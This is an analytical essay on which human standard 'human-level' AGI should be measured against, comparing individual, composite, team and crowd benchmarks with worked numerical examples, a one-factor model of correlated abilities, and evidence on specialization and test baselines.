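# One person or many experts: which human standard should artificial general intelligence be measured against?

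## Which human does "human-level" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, such as following an argument, drafting a contract or learning a language. It is called "general" in contrast to narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A chess program that can defeat every living grandmaster, for example, may be unable to answer a letter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, observes that many of the largest AI organizations now aim to build AGI in the coming decade.

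Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives this history. "Human-level AI" has long been a looser name for much the same thing. Both terms rest on a comparison with people, so they need a comparison class, meaning the people whose performance sets the bar for the AI. The informal definition refers only to "a human".

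In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, all academics at the University of California San Diego, start from this informal definition and find "a human" ambiguous. It could mean a top expert in each task, but then no individual qualifies. Their example is Marie Curie, who won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory. It could also mean a composite human with competence across the board, which is a high bar as well, since Albert Einstein transformed physics but could not speak Mandarin.

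Curie's case is about depth. Nobody stands at the top of every field, not even someone who stood at the top of two. Einstein's case is about breadth, and it is the more surprising, because hundreds of millions of quite ordinary people speak Mandarin. A standard that takes one ordinary skill from each of many ordinary people is already enough to shut out Einstein. Erika Johnson, in the university's own account of the article, quotes Chen on the resulting confusion: people imagine that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that". (Chen and his co-authors go on to conclude that current language models, held to what single people can do, already qualify.)

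Some writers go further and conclude that "human-level" is meaningless. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that there is no "human level" because people differ so much in any given kind of cognitive work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument more formally. People vary with their culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, so saying that a system performs "at the level of a human" lacks a reference point, and the comparison is sociological and unfit to be the basis of a theory. This seems right about the phrase on its own, but a comparison with people can still be meaningful. A claim that specifies the people, the tasks and a rule for combining the scores can be tested, and although it may well be sociological, that doesn't make it a worse claim.

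### How earlier definitions handled the question

Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was about arms races, and it discussed AI as something that might let a state produce weapons and fight wars without people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data, and planning a battle.

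Gubrud compares the machine with one brain on complexity and speed, but with a whole staff on the work it can do, because no mine manager is also a pilot, an intelligence analyst and a general. He never discussed the difference, and for his purpose he didn't need to. He wanted to know whether a war machine could run itself, and a state that wants to do without its staff has to fill every post. The passage requires only a machine that could take over from the people now in those posts, not one that could match the best general or the best pilot.

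The definition in Goertzel's book, which Burnell and colleagues reprint, does not mention humans. It covers AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This avoids the question of which human to use, but it leaves open how well a system must perform. A system could satisfy every clause and still do most things worse than a schoolchild, and anyone deciding how much variety is enough would probably compare the system with people.

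In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to some 550 people, most of them AI researchers, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They expected the term "human-level intelligence" to provoke resistance, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human was, but eventually agreed to answer.

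A typical human cannot perform surgery. If the comparison is with a typical member of the public, a machine that operated no better than an untrained person would count as having mastered the surgeon's profession, which nobody can have intended. The sensible reading is that the machine must match the typical surgeon at surgery and the typical accountant at accounting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, takes it this way and refers to "typical practitioners". So although the standard sounds like one average person, it is an average specialist in each profession.

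In retrospect, Müller and Bostrom were unhappy with the word "most" too, because it might mean most professions or the professions that most working people have. Suppose an economy has ten professions and one of them employs 60% of the workforce. A machine that masters the other nine can do most professions, but only 40% of workers' jobs.

Later in the same questionnaire, they changed the standard from the typical specialist to the best one. They asked how likely it is, given that high-level machine intelligence exists, that within two years, or within thirty, a machine will exist whose ability "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. These estimates don't cleanly measure the distance between the typical specialist and the best one, because the question asked about greatly surpassing the best. Still,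 the median respondent did not expect a machine that had reached the level of the typical specialist to be far past the best one soon afterwards.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every" avoids the problem with "most", but "human workers" is still ambiguous, since it could mean the best worker at each task or the one an employer would ordinarily hire. The mention of cost suggests the ordinary hire, because an employer would compare the cost of a machine with the wages of people actually available. However, the survey's separate milestones for single tasks used the performance of human experts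 or professionals as the standard.

OpenAI's 2018 charter has probably had more influence than any of these. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People earn most of their money at what they have trained for, so the humans who now do economically valuable work are mostly specialists, and the natural comparison is job by job. The definition doesn't specify how good a specialist the machine must outperform, so the standard could be the median copywriter or the best one.

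OpenAI tied a promise to this definition. If another project that is safety-conscious and shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that is two years from outperforming the median professional may be much further from outperforming the best, so whether the promise applies can depend on which humans are used for comparison, and the charter does not specify them.

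### Four standards

More recent authors tend to be explicit about whom they have in mind, and their choices fall under four standards.

The *individual standard* compares the AI with one person's performance across all domains, including those the person is bad at. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adopts something close to this, under which an AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper excludes "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know and can do between them, and calls its target human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level AI". In practice, it uses a list of abilities that well-educated people frequently have. One adult may not have all of them, so the person who sets the bar is still partly hypothetical. This matters little as long as nearly every educated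 adult has nearly every ability on the list.

Under the *composite standard*, the AI is compared in each domain with a specialist in that domain, so the bar comes from many people. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He writes that no human has this kind of intelligence, but that large collections of top experts would if combined. He asks the reader to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of, combined into one person who also speaks a hundred languages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the same bar, under the name "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", next to Müller and Bostrom's much lower one. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

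Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets an even higher standard. He told the newsletter Big Technology that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to develop a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity. His standard therefore includes the abilities of historical figures such as Einstein, who does not qualify as a composite human for Chen and colleagues because he didn't speak Mandarin.

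The *team standard* compares the AI with several people who work together on one task. It is easy to confuse with the composite, which also involves many specialists but measures the AI against each one separately, such as a lawyer in law and a doctor in medicine. Designing a medical records system that doctors will use and that complies with privacy law takes legal, medical and programming skill at once, and the result depends on how well the specialists explain themselves to each other. A team can do better than its best member would alone if its members catch each other's mistakes, or worse if meetings take too much time or the wrong person wins the argument. Genewein and colleagues reserve this standard for a level beyond AGI, artificial superintelligence, which they informally describe as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. Aguirre's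 phrase about experts "combined" could mean either a composite or a team, and the two may perform differently.

The *crowd standard* compares the AI with the average or median of many people's answers to the same question. The members of the crowd need not cooperate or know of one another. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and guess 70, 95 and 140. Their errors are 30, 5 and 40. The mean of their guesses is about 101.7, an error of 1.7, which is smaller than any individual's error because the high and low guesses partly cancel. In general, the squared error of the mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. In this example, that is about 841.7 minus 838.9, or 2.8, the square of the mean's error.

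So "the average human" can mean two different things on a test like this. An AI that does better than the typical guesser has an error below 30, the median of the three people's errors. An AI that does better than the average of their guesses has an error below 1.7, which none of the three people achieved. Reports that an AI outperformed "the average" of a group of people are hard to interpret unless you know whether that average is of their scores or their answers.

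### The individual and composite standards in numbers

To state exactly how the individual and composite standards differ, let x(i,d) be person i's score in domain d, and let AI(d) be the AI's score in that domain.

The AI matches a single person across all domains if there is a person i such that AI(d) ≥ x(i,d) for every domain d. The comparison must use the same person in every domain.

The AI matches every person at everything if AI(d) ≥ x(i,d) for every person i and domain d. This is the same as requiring AI(d) to be at least the maximum of x(i,d) over all people in each domain. The maximum in law may come from one person and the maximum in medicine from another. So, ties aside, "better than every human at everything" is the same condition as "at least as good as a composite of the best specialists", although the first sounds like a comparison with one person at a time.

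The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three specialists (A, B and C), a generalist (D) and an AI. The last two columns become relevant later.

| | Law | Medicine | Programming | Average of these three | Remembering last week's work | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53.3 | 95 | 63.8 |
| B | 35 | 85 | 40 | 53.3 | 95 | 63.8 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 95 | 56.7 | 95 | 66.3 |
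| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 68.8 |
| Composite of the best | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 91.3 |
| AI | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 10 | 58.8 |

The AI's average across law, medicine and programming is higher than that of any of the four people. It also beats D in every domain, so it meets the individual standard when D is the person used for comparison. It falls short of the composite in all three domains, by 15, 10 and 20 points. Using the same table, one person could therefore report that this AI is better than any human, and another that it is worse than human experts at everything.

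The AI meets the individual standard only because D is in the comparison class. A beats it in law, B in medicine and C in programming. Without D, the AI would fail the standard with the same scores, although its average would still be 18 points above the best average among the remaining people. An average can hide a loss in one domain, and the individual standard as written here doesn't allow the AI to lose to the person it is compared with in any domain.

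The condition is also too generous, because "some one person" includes people who are poor at everything. If a fifth person scored 20 in all three domains, an AI with the same scores would match that person everywhere. Any serious version has to say what sort of person counts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with "well-educated". Adding people to the comparison class can only make the individual standard easier, because the AI might match one of them in every domain, but it can only make the composite of the best harder, because one of them might set a new record in some domain.

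The second effect is large. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 people will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. On an IQ-style scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those are scores of roughly 138 and 158. The standard set by a composite of the best people therefore depends on how many people were eligible to contribute to it. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to equal the highest score in their human sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

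Dividing the domains more finely also raises the bar. Suppose that medicine consists of diagnosis and surgery in equal parts, that B's 85 comes from 95 in diagnosis and 75 in surgery, and that another doctor has 73 and 95, for an overall 84. The composite scores 85 if medicine is one domain, but 95 in both diagnosis and surgery if they are separate domains, though no doctor has improved. If every problem is its own domain, the composite gets credit for every problem that anyone solved, and some published human baselines for AI tests are of this kind.

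A composite can also be made up of median professionals instead of the best ones, which is the sensible reading of Müller and Bostrom's definition. If the median practicing lawyer, doctor and programmer scored 70, 70 and 72 on these tests, the AI's scores of 75 would meet that standard but not the one set by the best professionals.

Population medians set an even lower standard, because most people have no training in any given profession. Among A, B, C and D, the medians are 47.5 in law, 52.5 in medicine and 50 in programming. D scores well above all three. An AI with scores of 50, 55 and 52 would also exceed them, but it would not match any of the four people in every domain, because A is better at law, B at medicine, C at programming, and D at all three. An AI can therefore be above the median in every domain and still fail the individual standard.

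Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, then report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms in each faculty. Testers call the people's scores, together with the rule for combining them, a human baseline. Burnell and colleagues write that scoring above the median in all ten faculties shows that a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but it doesn't follow that the system matches half of the people across all ten, because the half it outperforms in memory may not be the half it outperforms in reasoning.

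High scores in each faculty guarantee that an AI matches most people across the board only when those scores are near the top of the scale. If an AI is at the 99th percentile in each of ten faculties, at most 1% of people beat it in any one of them, so at most 10% beat it in at least one, and it matches at least 90% of people in all ten. At the 95th percentile, it is guaranteed to match only half of people, and at the median, it might match nobody. These are worst cases, and the true figures would be higher because human abilities tend to go together. Finding out how much higher requires comparing the AI with each person's full set of ten scores, not with ten separate medians.

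So far the AI in the table has looked like a strong generalist. Suppose we add a fourth domain, remembering last week's work, in which every person scores 95 and the AI scores 10. Nobody would think to list this ability among A's qualifications, but the AI now scores below everyone in it, including D, and so fails the individual standard whichever person we choose. Its average also falls from the highest of the five to the lowest.

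On a single list of domains, the composite of the best is a harder standard than the individual one. An AI that reaches the maximum in each domain has reached every person's score in each domain, so it matches any one person. The converse fails, as the AI's original scores in law, medicine and programming show. The proof that the composite is harder also requires both standards to use the same list. Suppose an AI scores 95 in all three professions and 10 in remembering last week's work. It matches the composite of the world's leading specialists on the three professions, but it fails when measured against D, an unremarkable generalist, across all four domains.

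Lists that begin from paid work are especially likely to produce this result. Nobody is paid just for having an ability that every adult has, so such an ability seldom appears as a separate item on a list of professions or economically valuable tasks. A list that begins from psychology will include it. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on about a century of test results, and gave each ability ten points out of 100. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them. GPT-4, from 2023, also scored zero in long-term memory storage. In total, GPT-5 scored 57 and GPT-4 scored 27.

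Hendrycks and colleagues tested those two models in 2025, and later systems may do better. The scores show a jagged profile, with very strong performance in some abilities and very weak performance in others. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at the full 100, so extra skill in mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. GPT-5 would have shown no weakness on a test of only mathematics and writing, however expert the people it was compared with.

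## How rare an all-round expert is

The distance between a composite and a real person depends on how strongly abilities correlate. If one person were best at everything, the composite would be that person. If abilities were unrelated, the person with the best memory would usually be mediocre at reasoning, and the composite would far exceed everyone who contributed to it. Real people fall between these extremes, and a small model gives a rough idea of where.

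### A model with one general factor

Take ten domains, and put people's scores in each on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the model, a person's score in a domain is

x = √ρ·g + √(1−ρ)·e

The general factor g is a single number for each person that raises or lowers all ten scores together. The term e is specific to the domain, so each person has ten values of it. Both g and e follow the standard normal distribution. The square roots keep the variance of every score at 1 and make the correlation between any two domains equal to ρ. The ten scores are unrelated at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1.

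To find the share of people who exceed some threshold t in all ten domains, start with people who have the same g. Their domain-specific parts are independent, so their chance of exceeding t in all ten is their chance of doing so in one, raised to the tenth power. Averaging over all values of g gives

share = ∫ φ(g) · [Φ((√ρ·g − t) / √(1−ρ))]¹⁰ dg

where φ(g) describes how common each value of g is, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The threshold is 0 for the median, about 1.28 for the 90th percentile and about 2.33 for the 99th.

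Two of the results can be calculated without an integral. If ρ = 0, the share above the median in all ten domains is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If ρ = 0.5, g and e have equal weights, so a person is above the median in a domain when g is larger than −e, and above it in all ten when g is larger than all ten values of −e. Those ten values and g are independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest. The share is therefore 1/11, or about 9.1%.

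| Share of people above the threshold in all ten domains | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1/3 | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 5/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 9 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 370 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 106,000 | 1 in 41,000 |

In a town of 10,000 adults, about a hundred people reach the 99th percentile in any one domain, so a composite at that level is easy to assemble. If the correlation between domains, ρ, is 0.5, you would need a city of roughly 100,000 adults to expect one person who reaches that level in all ten. The correlation matters more as the threshold rises. Raising ρ from 1/3 to 5/9 makes people above the median in every domain about two and a half times as common, but people above the 99th percentile in every domain more than a hundred times as common.

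### How strongly human abilities go together

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first principal component of a set of tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. This component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If ten tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, its share of the variance is (1 + 9ρ)/10, so 40% implies ρ = 1/3 and 60% implies ρ = 5/9, the values used in the table.

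Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, report the correlations between the fifteen subtests of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults, in 1,000 people aged 20 to 54. All 105 correlations are positive, from 0.17 to 0.76, with an average of 0.44. Digit span and letter–number sequencing, which both require people to hold items in mind, correlate at 0.71. Vocabulary and a speed test called cancellation correlate at only 0.20.

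A single subtest is a narrow and rather noisy measure, however, and an overall score for something as broad as reasoning would draw on several. Schmank and colleagues sort the subtests into four broader abilities: acquired knowledge, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The correlations between the total scores for these abilities, calculated from the printed table, range from 0.39 to 0.67 and average 0.57. So 0.5 is a sensible value for the kind of broad mental abilities that intelligence tests cover.

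This value of ρ may be too high for a more varied list, and a lower ρ would make all-round experts rarer. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the correlations between cognitive tests range from only 0.30 to about 0.41. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, fewer than half of the task battery's correlations reached 0.1, although the researchers deliberately included tasks that they did not expect to relate strongly to fluid intelligence.

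The bottom row of the table is the least reliable because it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, and a sample of 1,000 people is too small to confirm or refute a claim about one person in 100,000.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

The model is a natural fit for Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress toward AGI, which also has ten domains and scores an AI by percentile in each. Burnell and colleagues start with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that draw on the others, problem solving and social cognition. They want to test the AI on tasks it has not seen and have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. The adults in the sample would get the same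 instructions and tools as the AI.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, and Burnell and colleagues explain how to read three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. If the correlation between faculties is ρ = 0.5, ten out of every eleven people have a profile like this. The reading can still be right, since most people do struggle with something. But an AI at or above the median on every faculty, which may sound like an ordinary adult, has much more even abilities than an ordinary adult does.

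Their claim that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample does not hold in this model. The weakest case is a system exactly at the median on each. It does at least as well as a given person on every faculty only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. With ρ = 0.5, the share of such people is again 1/11 by symmetry, so the system matches about 9% of the sample. At the other values of ρ in the table, the figure is between 0.1% and 11%. To match half the sample on every faculty with ρ = 0.5, the system would have to be at about the 86th percentile on each.

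The statement is true if "match" refers to a person's average across the ten faculties. Under the model, half of all people have a lower average than a system that scores at the median in every faculty. But a profile is supposed to show the strengths and weaknesses that an average hides, and Burnell and colleagues themselves treat a weakness in a single faculty as a reason to expect failures at tasks that most people can do.

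Their third reading is much more accurate. They describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample across the entire cognitive space. With ρ = 0.5, it matches about 93% of people on every faculty, a little more than the guaranteed minimum of 90%. Each of the remaining people beats it on at least one faculty, usually one or two.

Hardly anyone scores at the 99th percentile in every ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the chance of finding one who does is about 1%. So although Burnell and colleagues start from a representative sample of ordinary adults, the top of their scale is effectively a composite of different people.

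Their footnote on requiring the sample maximum, which they call a "somewhat stronger test", sets a standard even further from what one person can do, because it combines the top scores of different people. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score in each faculty will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the composite has that score in all ten faculties. A person's average across the faculties varies less than a single score, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between faculties, the standard deviation of these averages is √(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 0.74, so the best all-rounder in the sample will on average be about 2.40 standard deviations above the mean. On a scale with 15 points to the standard deviation, the composite is 49 points above the mean and the best real person is 36.

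A maximum is also a less stable bar than the 99th percentile, because in each faculty it depends on one person. If that person had been ill on the day of the test, the bar would be lower. About ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above the 99th percentile, so losing one of them changes little. The maximum also rises as the sample grows, while the 99th percentile stays roughly the same, so the two bars are close together with 100 people and a standard deviation and a half apart with 10,000. The paper's illustration blurs the two, since its example of a 99th-percentile profile exceeds the sample maximum on every faculty.

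### Training time

The model leaves out competition for training time, which matters much more for professions than for faculties. Becoming a surgeon prevents most people from also becoming a patent lawyer, because each takes years of training, whereas having a large vocabulary doesn't reduce anyone's ability to concentrate. Expertise in one field then tends to go with less expertise in others, which would be a negative correlation, and the model can only produce correlations of zero or more.

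Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone has the same total training time, and that a person's score in each of ten fields depends only on the time spent on it, in direct proportion. Everyone's ten scores then add up to the same total, and the average correlation between fields is −1/9. If the median in each field equals the mean, nobody can be above the median in all ten, because their scores would add up to more than that total. Talent and diligence vary, so the real limit is less strict. Still, for professions, the one-factor numbers are better read as an upper limit on how common all-round experts are.

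In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) explains why the pressure to specialize should increase over time. New inventors have to learn their way to the frontier of knowledge, and each generation's discoveries give the next one more to learn. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower part of the field. In his model, the time an education takes depends on its breadth multiplied by the depth of knowledge in the field, so someone with a fixed amount of time to study must halve their breadth whenever the depth doubles.

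Jones tested this on patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors, and among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialization, he checked how often inventors working alone switched technical fields from one patent to the next. Switching became about 6% less likely per decade. He left out teams because a team can enter a new field by adding someone who knows it.

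Jones also compared fields. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents that those cite, and so on. Inventors in deeper areas worked in larger teams and changed fields less often, but they were hardly any older when they first patented. The average age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories of technology, from furniture to nuclear technology. So when there was more to learn, inventors mostly learned a smaller part of it instead of studying for longer. The age figures come from a sample that Jones acknowledges is not random, and patents are only one kind of expert work, but the pattern is what you would expect if people have to give up breadth to gain depth.

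The trend toward teams seems to have continued. PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality* reports that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.7 in 1976 to 3.2 in 2025, while the share of patents with a single inventor fell from 58% to 23%. This is weaker evidence of specialization than the behavior of people who invent alone, because teams could also be growing for other reasons, such as cheaper communication.

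Even the most celebrated innovators are starting later. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) studied Nobel Prize winners and inventors listed in histories of technology, and found that their average age at their great achievement rose by about six years during the twentieth century. From the Americans in this group, he estimated that the typical age of becoming active in research rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, with no compensating gain in productivity later in life. Someone who takes until 31 to reach the frontier of one field has little time to reach it in a second, and not enough to reach it in ten.

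C. Esposito argues, in research reported by UCLA Anderson Review, that knowledge goes out of date and that economic models may therefore overstate how much newcomers have to learn. If so, the burden of knowledge may grow more slowly than Jones's theory implies. But it would have to shrink enormously before one person could be an expert in everything.

### Specialists outside their own field

GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, directly measures how much specialists' performance drops outside their specialty. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Highly skilled people who were not experts in the question's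 field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

Random guessing would score 25%, so the gap is wider than it looks. If people either know the answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means knowing about 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means knowing about 53%. The question writers aimed for questions that outsiders couldn't look up, so a random selection of science questions would probably show a smaller gap. Still, on questions like these, intelligent people with half an hour and a search engine did much worse than people with years in the field.

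The 65% is also a composite of biologists' scores on biology, physicists' on physics and chemists' on chemistry. Suppose the three subjects made up equal parts of the test and a biologist scored 65% on biology and 34% on each of the others. The biologist would score about 44% overall. An AI that scored 50% in every subject would beat such a specialist on the whole test but lose to them in their own subject, and it would be 15 points below the 65% usually given for human experts.

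Comparisons with AI often also mix two sets of questions. Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both of the experts who checked them answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Because the subset was chosen this way, those experts scored 100% on it, and the 65% from the full set is not a baseline for it. Krakauer's curve for the best AI scores on Diamond, fitted to models released up to the end of 2025, levels off at about 92%. Comparing that with the experts' 65% sets a single system against a composite of specialists who answered a different set of questions.

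## The argument for measuring AI against one person

The main argument for the individual standard has three steps. It starts from the fact that hardly anyone is an expert in everything, so almost everybody would fail a test that only an all-round expert could pass.

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. Essentially no individual meets the composite standard, so that standard tests for something else, such as ideal expertise or the collective intelligence of many people.
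3. The right test for AGI is therefore the breadth and depth of ability found in individuals.

This can be called the exclusion argument, because the objection is that the composite standard excludes individual people, from whom we got the idea of general intelligence.

The first two steps show that an AI could have general intelligence without meeting the composite standard, since passing can't be necessary if people have general intelligence and fail. These steps don't quite show that the composite tests for something other than general intelligence. A composite of the best specialists may simply demand far more of what individuals already have, just as running 100 metres in nine seconds would be a test of speed even though nobody has done it. The argument still holds, because a test can measure the right ability and demand more of it than general intelligence requires.

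The third step is harder to defend. Under the exclusion argument, the bar has to be low enough for individuals to clear, but the argument doesn't establish which individuals. If people of every level of ability have general intelligence, the bar has to be low enough for the least able. Requiring basic literacy would then be too strict, because most people who have ever lived could not read. Someone who believes that apes and dogs are generally intelligent could use the same reasoning to reject any test that a dog would fail.

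One response is to drop the requirement for depth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes generality and level of intelligence as two independent dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that AGI came with language. Most people who use the exclusion argument want more depth than that, and they have to base this requirement on something else, usually an idea of what a normal or educated adult can do.

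### Half of all jobs

The argument also requires that no individual meets the standard in question, which depends on whether the standard counts what a person could do after training. A professor might hold that an AI is definitely AGI if it can replace more than half of the jobs people now do, because an average person could do an average number of jobs after some finite training, and a machine should be no different. A skeptic might reply that nobody, living or dead, can do more than half of all jobs, and certainly not better than the average worker in each. On the skeptic's view, a superintelligent machine would pass the professor's test, but one that was only as capable as a person would fail.

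The professor could reasonably reply that many people work as cashiers, clerks or assembly-line workers, and that a capable adult might learn most such jobs in about three weeks. Quite a few people might therefore pass if "half of all jobs" means the jobs held by half of all workers, but probably nobody would if it means half of the occupations on an official list, where cashier and neurosurgeon each count once.

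Even the version that counts workers needs two adjustments. The world's cashiers speak to their customers in hundreds of languages, so the test has to assume that the capable adult speaks all of them, though no individual does. The test must also ask whether the AI could do any one of these jobs, because no person does half of the world's jobs at the same time. With these changes, the professor's test is closer to an individual standard than the skeptic allows, but it then measures how quickly someone can learn a job more than what they can already do.

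### How Chen and colleagues use the argument

The article by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* rests on the exclusion argument. They assume that humans have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nobody does, and then remove requirements that they think humans don't meet or don't need to. Johnson lists four such requirements: perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty; universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task; similarity to humans, since the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture; and superintelligence.

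The exclusion argument shows that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, universal mastery or superintelligence, because individuals lack all three. It can't show that similarity to humans is also unnecessary, because every human is similar to humans. Chen and colleagues argue for that separately, relying on imagined cases such as an intelligent alien.

Chen and colleagues then look for evidence at three levels. According to Johnson, the Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that frontier LLMs already meet the first two levels, and that this is enough. In a Turing test that other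 San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges decided that GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, much more often than they decided this about the real people.

Hardly any individual reaches the expert level in several domains at once, but that level is evidence of general intelligence, not a requirement for it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes its claim that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

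The same test result may be weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. If a stranger solves olympiad problems, we can safely assume that she also remembers what she did last Tuesday, because human abilities go together and nearly every adult has the basic ones. An AI can excel at mathematics while lacking basic abilities, which is rare in people, so its mathematical skill doesn't support the same assumption. We can accept weaker evidence for people partly because we already know so much about them.

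Measuring AI against one person also requires evaluating one AI, and "frontier LLMs" are several. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only formalized and checked it, so it is not direct evidence of what Astra can do. Crediting one AI with the best results of many would mean comparing a composite of AIs with one person. In practice this is probably a small problem for Chen and colleagues, because the same few models tend to lead in most areas.

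### Replies that leave the comparison alone

Most of the published replies to the article would apply whichever humans you chose as the standard, because they attack the step from behavior to intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating minds and LLMs as two black boxes. Engineers built LLMs to predict the next piece of text, and in his view this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require behavior that the known mechanism can't explain. This requirement seems too strong, because people would then no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained their behavior.

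In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could answer every typed question correctly without being intelligent at all. He thinks we can reasonably demand more of a machine than of a person, because we already know that other people produce their answers in roughly the way we do. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* argues that Chen and colleagues beg the question, and that we need to know what intelligence is before discussing whether a machine has it. Both objections would apply whether the standard were Einstein, a well-educated adult or a whole university.

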